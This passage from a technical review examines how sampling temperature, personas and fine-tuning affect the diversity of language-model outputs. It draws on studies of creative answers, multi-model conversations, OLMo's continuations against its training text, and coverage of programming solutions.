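The human answers were 87 very short stories from Reddit, 3,047 unusual uses for five everyday objects, and 659 slogans for an imaginary smartphone. Azad and Baten drew 50 model answers per prompt at T = 1. They then tested other temperatures with 10 answers each: 0.7 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.3 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also wrote 32 personas that combined high or low levels of five personality traits. The last column below is the change in ρ from the lowest temperature to the highest:

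| Task and model | ρ, plain prompt, T = 1 | ρ, personas, T = 1 | Gain across temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.616 | 0.048 |
| Stories, Claude | 0.486 | 0.699 | 0.198 |
| Stories, Gemini | 0.446 | 0.724 | 0.023 |
| Uses, GPT-5.4 | 0.526 | 0.507 | 0.014 |
| Uses, Claude | 0.309 | 0.739 | 0.143 |
| Uses, Gemini | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.146 |
| Slogans, GPT-5.4 | 0.179 | 0.927 | 0.163 |
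| Slogans, Claude | 0.673 | 0.960 | 0.254 |
| Slogans, Gemini | 0.660 | 0.926 | 0.141 |

Personas added 0.29 on average and raising the temperature added 0.13. This comparison favors temperature, because its gains are measured from a setting below 1, while the gains from personas are measured from T = 1.

For Claude, the whole diversity gain comes from raising the temperature from T = 0.3 to T = 1. Subtracting this gain from the values at T = 1 gives a rough estimate of diversity at T = 0.3. By that estimate, the higher temperature closed about 28% of the gap between Claude and people for stories, 17% for uses and 44% for slogans. Someone who already runs Claude at T = 1 can't get this gain by changing the setting.

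For the other two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, ρ rose at every step on slogans, and Gemini's also rose at every step on uses. The step from T = 1 to T = 1.3 therefore produced only part of the gain in the table. It closed at most about 20% of the remaining gap for GPT-5.4's slogans, and at most about 41% for Gemini's slogans and uses. In the other three cases, diversity did not rise steadily, and the total change was below 0.05. With 10 answers per temperature, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

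Personas at T = 1 closed 78% to 91% of the diversity gap with people for slogans and 39% to 50% for stories. For uses, they closed 62% with Claude and 34% with Gemini but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4. On slogans, GPT-5.4 started with less than a fifth of people's diversity and came close to matching it with personas. Raising the temperature recovered little of that diversity.

However, this comparison measured variety without checking quality. Some slogans written at T = 1.3, or in the voice of an unsuitable personality, may have been worse than the plain ones. Azad and Baten acknowledge that a model can gain diversity by sacrificing quality.

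The models may also have had a harder task than the people. Participants listed about seven slogans each, or up to six uses per object, and the comparison used one answer picked at random from each person's list, whereas the models had to give exactly one answer. Zhang and colleagues found that tuned models give more varied answers when the prompt asks for several, so part of the gap may come from asking the models for only one.

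The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When Azad and Baten reduced each story to a one-sentence plot summary, ρ rose to between 0.51 and 0.59, so some of the sameness was in the prose rather than the plot. For uses, they also counted how often two answers shared a basic idea, and ρ was between 0.72 and 0.94.

Those last figures make the models look more diverse than they are. Suppose two people have the same idea 2% of the time and two model answers share one 15% of the time. The model repeats itself more than seven times as often, but ρ is 0.85/0.98, or 0.87. When repeats are rare among people, this version of the ratio stays close to 1 even if the model is much more repetitive.

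### Three copies of a model in conversation

Temperature might have more effect in a long conversation, where one unusual remark can change what follows. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to each other with no topic or task. They tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4 at T = 0, 0.5, 0.9 (the default), 1.2 and 2, running three conversations of 200 rounds for each model at each temperature.

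They computed an embedding for each ten-round stretch of conversation. Diversity within a run is the distance between a stretch and the first one, so it measures how far the conversation has moved from its start. Diversity across runs is the distance between separate conversations at the same stage. They also counted the different words used so far.

Within runs, diversity was generally highest at intermediate temperatures and lower at both ends. At T = 2, the count of different words grew enormously while the conversations scarcely moved:

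| Model and measure | T = 0 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, different words | baseline | about 36 times as many |
| Phi-4, diversity within runs | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4, diversity across runs | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini, different words | baseline | about 21 times as many |
| GPT-4-mini, diversity within runs | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4-mini, diversity across runs | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The samples from T = 2 explain the contrast. By the second round, Phi-4 was writing strings of unrelated words, fragments of code and invented terms, and each new fragment counts as another word.

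The fall in embedding distance is more surprising, because Slocum and colleagues saw the same kind of measure keep rising as their model's text broke down. The difference may be that they compared single answers, whereas Kong and colleagues compared long stretches of conversation. Suppose any two garbled remarks have a cosine similarity of 0.3. If an embedding of 30 remarks works roughly like an average, the similarity between two such stretches is

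$$\frac{30 \times 0.3}{1 + 29 \times 0.3} \approx 0.93$$

The distance drops from 0.7 between single remarks to 0.07 between stretches because the random differences cancel out. Phi-4 was garbled almost from the start, so its later rounds were also compared with other nonsense. The low scores at T = 2 correctly show no distinct content, but they do not mean that the individual remarks resembled each other.

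Runs at T = 0 can differ even without random sampling, because each run gives the speakers new names and identifiers, and these small changes can send the conversation in another direction. For Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, separate runs differed more at T = 0 than at some higher temperatures. Changing even a name in the prompt can thus produce more variety than sampling does.

No temperature gave significantly more diversity than the default of 0.9, either within or across runs. The test used three conversations per model at each setting, so it could have missed a modest gain. If diversity peaks at intermediate temperatures, there would also be little to gain by changing the default, which is already in that range.

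Kong and colleagues found that Reddit discussions moved further from their openings than model conversations on the same topics and of the same length, with a distance 0.14 greater. This separate comparison did not vary the temperature.

The convergence may not come from preference tuning. A single model that kept responding to its own text also moved away from its starting point and then slowed down. So did two models that hobbyists had retrained to refuse fewer requests. None of these was a base model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of tuning from those of a model reading its own output. Yang and colleagues found that in base models too, the number of likely next tokens usually falls as a text gets longer, so the convergence could plausibly come from models reading their own output.

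Personas did not reliably help in these conversations, even when each speaker had a detailed biography based on a well-known scholar. The experiments on ideas used different personas for different answers, which adds variety between answers. Here, the same three personas took part in every run, so they could make the speakers differ without adding variety between conversations.

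## Matching the amount of variation without matching its content

A higher temperature can give a model's output the right amount of variety but the wrong content, as the earlier six-outcome example showed. Two experiments from September 2026 tested this on real models. One raised a base model's temperature until its output was as varied as its training text. The other looked for the temperature that made 100 attempts at a programming problem most likely to include a correct one.

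### OLMo and its training text

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) studies OLMo-1B-hf, an open base model with about 1 billion parameters that is older than OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 and has had no preference tuning. Its training corpus, Dolma, is public, so Wu and Farnia could compare the model's continuations with those in the corpus. By default, they took three tokens from a paragraph as a prefix and compared the paragraph's next two tokens with two sampled from the model.

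Each prefix usually has only one real continuation, so per-input diversity can't be measured directly. They divided one Vendi score by another instead:

$$\text{effective continuations} = \frac{\text{Vendi score of prefix–continuation pairs}}{\text{Vendi score of prefixes}}$$

The similarity of two pairs is the similarity of their prefixes multiplied by the similarity of their continuations. Suppose four pairs use two unrelated prefixes twice each, and all four continuations are unrelated. The pairs score 4 and the prefixes score 2, and dividing the first by the second gives 2 effective continuations. The logarithm of this number is the conditional entropy. The measure works only when some prefixes resemble each other, because if all the prefixes are unrelated, the result is 1 whatever the continuations are.

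Across 20,000 pairs, OLMo scored 297 at T = 1, 12% below the training text's 339. Country names also varied less in OLMo's output, with an effective number of 42 countries compared with 54 in the training text. Raising the temperature increased OLMo's conditional entropy, which matched the training text's at about T = 1.9.

### What the added variety consisted of

Wu and Farnia then checked whether the continuations at T = 1.9 resembled the real ones, partly by measuring precision, the share of outputs that fall within the range of the reference texts. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, define that range with embeddings. They draw a ball around each reference text, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference texts, and count an output as within the range if it falls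 in any ball.

For example, if three reference texts lie on a line at 0, 1 and 5, and k = 1, their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 4. An output at −2 is outside all three balls, but one at 8 is inside the largest, although it is 3 away from the nearest reference text and the output at −2 is only 2 away. Isolated reference texts therefore let distant outputs count toward precision.

The other check was the negative log-likelihood, which is high when an independent language model gives a continuation a low probability after the same prefix. These are the results:

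| Continuations | Precision | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1.000 | 4.679 |
| OLMo, T ≈ 1.9 | 0.930 | 4.938 |
| OLMo, reweighted samples | 0.979 | 3.713 |

The temperature that matched the amount of variety, T = 1.9, did not reproduce the training distribution. At that temperature, 7% of the continuations fell outside the range of the training text. Assuming natural logarithms, their typical likelihood was about 23% lower than that of the real continuations.

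This loss is small, but the continuations were probably only two tokens long. If each token had the same independent chance of leaving the training text's range, fewer than 0.1% of 200-token texts would stay within it. This estimate is rough because a longer context would change the probabilities.

The table has no row for OLMo at T = 1, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from raising the temperature. The training text's precision is 1 by definition, because each text lies at the centre of its own ball, and a fresh sample from Dolma might well score lower. The table also omits recall, which would show how much of the training text's range the higher temperature had recovered. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that chat models tend to have higher precision and lower recall than base models, so a remedy for the effects of tuning most needs to raise recall.

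The last row of the table is Wu and Farnia's own method, which generates ten continuations per prefix and reweights them to raise conditional entropy while staying close to the original weights. In a separate demonstration with a prompt about a North American city, reweighting lowered Toronto's share from 20.6% to 17.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%. It also moved Miami ahead of Denver, which a sequence-level temperature couldn't do because it can't change the order of answers.

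The reweighted samples had better precision than those at T = 1.9, but their negative log-likelihood is harder to interpret. It was 0.97 below the training text's, while at T = 1.9 it was only 0.26 above, so T = 1.9 did better on this measure if the aim is to resemble the training text. The two methods may also have added different amounts of variety. In another test, reweighting raised OLMo's effective continuations by only 3%, and the comparison with temperature doesn't include the entropy of the reweighted samples.

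There is a more general reason to expect a poor match at T = 1.9. Training adjusts a base model's scores to make the real next tokens as likely as possible. It could have roughly halved all the scores if that had helped, so dividing them by 1.9 afterwards almost certainly makes the real continuations less likely.

Some of the added probability also goes to bad tokens. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried many next tokens at one point in a story by Qwen3.5-35B. For each one, they let the model finish the text with its most likely tokens, and a second step used a language model to judge whether the result was valid. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the model's ranking, so raising the temperature enough to sample the rare valid ones also makes the invalid ones around them more likely.

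### The base model as an imperfect standard

If OLMo is less varied than its training text, restoring a tuned model to its base model's level of variation would still leave it less varied than human writing. Larger models had this gap too, with Olmo 3 7B scoring 12% below its training text at T = 1. The gap shrank when the model had more context, falling to 1.5% for OLMo-1B with 32-token prefixes and 16-token continuations.

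The test design may account for part of this. Wu and Farnia took paragraphs from anywhere in a document but gave the model only the prefix, as if the document began there. The real continuations could therefore reflect varied earlier context that the model didn't have.

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with the OLMo result. It reports an entropy of about 0.6 per word for model output and 0.72 for written American English, and changing the temperature had little effect. Earlier work found the opposite problem, that entropy per token was too high. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that entropy rises as GPT-2 and an older type of network generate longer texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a similar result from 2020, in which entropy matched the log loss at first and then rose above it.

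Log loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to real text. It equals the text's entropy plus a penalty for the model's errors, so a model whose entropy matches its log loss is at least as unpredictable as the text. By this measure, a base model may need a lower temperature. A model can be this unpredictable and still lack variety, because it can spread probability over many tokens whose embeddings are similar. A base model is still a useful reference for measuring what tuning changed, but matching it doesn't guarantee the variety of human text.

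### Programs at temperatures up to 3

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested sampling temperature on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems with extended tests. The model whose temperature they raised, which they call the "base model", was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model. They didn't test a model from before instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show how much of the original variety the higher temperature restored.

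They measured coverage, the chance that at least one of 100 programs passes all the tests. Their standard procedure draws 200 programs per problem. If c of them pass, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{200-c}{100}\Big/\binom{200}{100}$$

One passing program out of 200 gives a problem a score of 50%, and two give it about 75%.

Fithian and colleagues also measured how much the passing programs differ in structure. A program's syntax tree shows how its parts fit together, and the edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes that must be added, removed or relabelled to turn one into the other. They averaged this distance over pairs of passing programs and divided by the size of the problem's largest tree.

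Suppose the task is to add two numbers. In simplified form, the tree for `return a + b` has five nodes: return, operation, name, plus and name. The tree for `return sum([a, b])` has six: return, call, name, list, name and name. Three edits turn the first tree into the second: relabelling the operation as a call, relabelling the plus as a name, and adding a list. The distance is therefore 3/6 = 0.5. The distance between `return a + b` and `return x + y`, which differ only in their variable names, is 0.

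The researchers compared raising the temperature with fine-tuning a model for coverage. To make the training data, they had the instruct model write five solutions to each problem in sequence, each time asking for an approach different from the earlier ones. They then trained the model to produce each solution from the problem alone, without checking whether the solutions were correct.

They tried twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 on the instruct model. Coverage peaked at T = 2.6 and dropped steeply near T = 3:

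| Model | Coverage with 100 programs | Structural difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, T = 0.8 | 0.851 | 0.072 |
| Instruct, T = 2.6 | 0.910 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuned for coverage, T = 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.264 |

In Fithian and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from T = 0.8 to T = 2.6 closed about 54% of the gap with the fine-tuned model in both coverage and structural difference. Structural difference more than doubled, though it didn't reach the fine-tuned model's level at any temperature they tried. They conclude that a higher temperature recovers some coverage but not structural diversity, which is a sharper contrast than their figures support.

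The remaining gap in coverage is less certain, because it amounts to about eight problems and the confidence intervals overlap. The comparison also favours temperature slightly, because the researchers picked the best of twelve settings after seeing the results. The fine-tuned model had trained on the same problems it was tested on, though without information about which solutions were correct. When the researchers trained it on half the problems and tested it on the other half, it still reached 0.956.

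The structural scores also need some caution. They use only the first ten programs per problem and exclude problems where fewer than two of those programs pass. If more programs fail at a high temperature, the average covers a different and probably easier set of problems. Adding a redundant line of code also changes the tree without changing the method, so part of the increase may not be useful variety.

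### Why code could withstand T = 2.6

Without truncation, Slocum and colleagues' DPO-trained Mistral model wrote almost only nonsense above T = 1.5. The programming result looks far better partly because coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes, however many others fail. If every problem had a pass rate of 2.4% per attempt, 100 attempts would give a coverage of 0.91. Fithian and colleagues don't report the pass rate of a single attempt at T = 2.6, so most of the programs may have been broken. By the usual definition, coherence could have collapsed well below the temperature where coverage peaked.

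A theorem by Banayeeanzade and colleagues helps explain why discarding failures matters so much. It applies to samplers that cut off unlikely tokens. If at most a share δ of the outputs may be invalid, the share of valid outputs that the sampler can still reach is at most

$$(1-\delta)^{-C}e^{-cm}$$

where m is the number of steps at which valid and invalid tokens are mixed, and c and C are positive constants. If the sampler had to give up 20% of the valid continuations at each such step, it could reach only 11% of them after ten steps and 0.001% after fifty. A reader who wants nearly every story to make sense needs a small δ. A programmer with automatic tests can accept a δ close to 1, which loosens the limit considerably.

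Short outputs probably help too, since they stay free of errors at higher temperatures than long ones. The prompt asks only for the body of a function, with no explanation. Fithian and colleagues don't report output lengths, but if a program has 50 tokens and any bad token ruins it, a 2.4% pass rate corresponds to an error rate of about 7% per token.

But this doesn't explain a temperature as high as 2.6. In the invented story model from earlier, the error rate passes 7% at about T = 1.3. Slocum and colleagues also counted only correct answers over many attempts in their mathematics test, yet T = 1.2 did worse than T = 1 on hard problems.

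The instruct model was probably also very confident about most tokens. Code often leaves little choice about the next token, as when a bracket follows a function's name. This model's passing programs were nearly identical in structure at T = 0.8, and Ansari found that Qwen3 4B gave almost the same "random" number every time. Fithian and colleagues didn't measure token confidence, so this is an inference.

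To see how much confidence would be needed, suppose each step has one good token and 100,000 equally unlikely bad ones. To keep the error rate at 5% per token, the good token's score must exceed each of the others by about 20 points at T = 1.4 and about 38 points at T = 2.6. With the 38-point lead, raising the temperature from 2.6 to 3 increases the error rate from 5% to 27%. The chance of generating a 50-token program without an error then falls from 8% to practically zero, which would produce a steep drop like the one observed.

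Top-p truncation may also have helped. Fithian and colleagues used top-p = 0.95 in their main tests but don't state whether they kept it for the temperature sweep. If they did, sampling errors could have occurred only at steps where the top token had less than 95% of the probability after the temperature was raised. Top-p is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Slocum and colleagues' chat answers became almost entirely nonsensical above T = 1.7 with a slightly stricter cutoff of 0.9.
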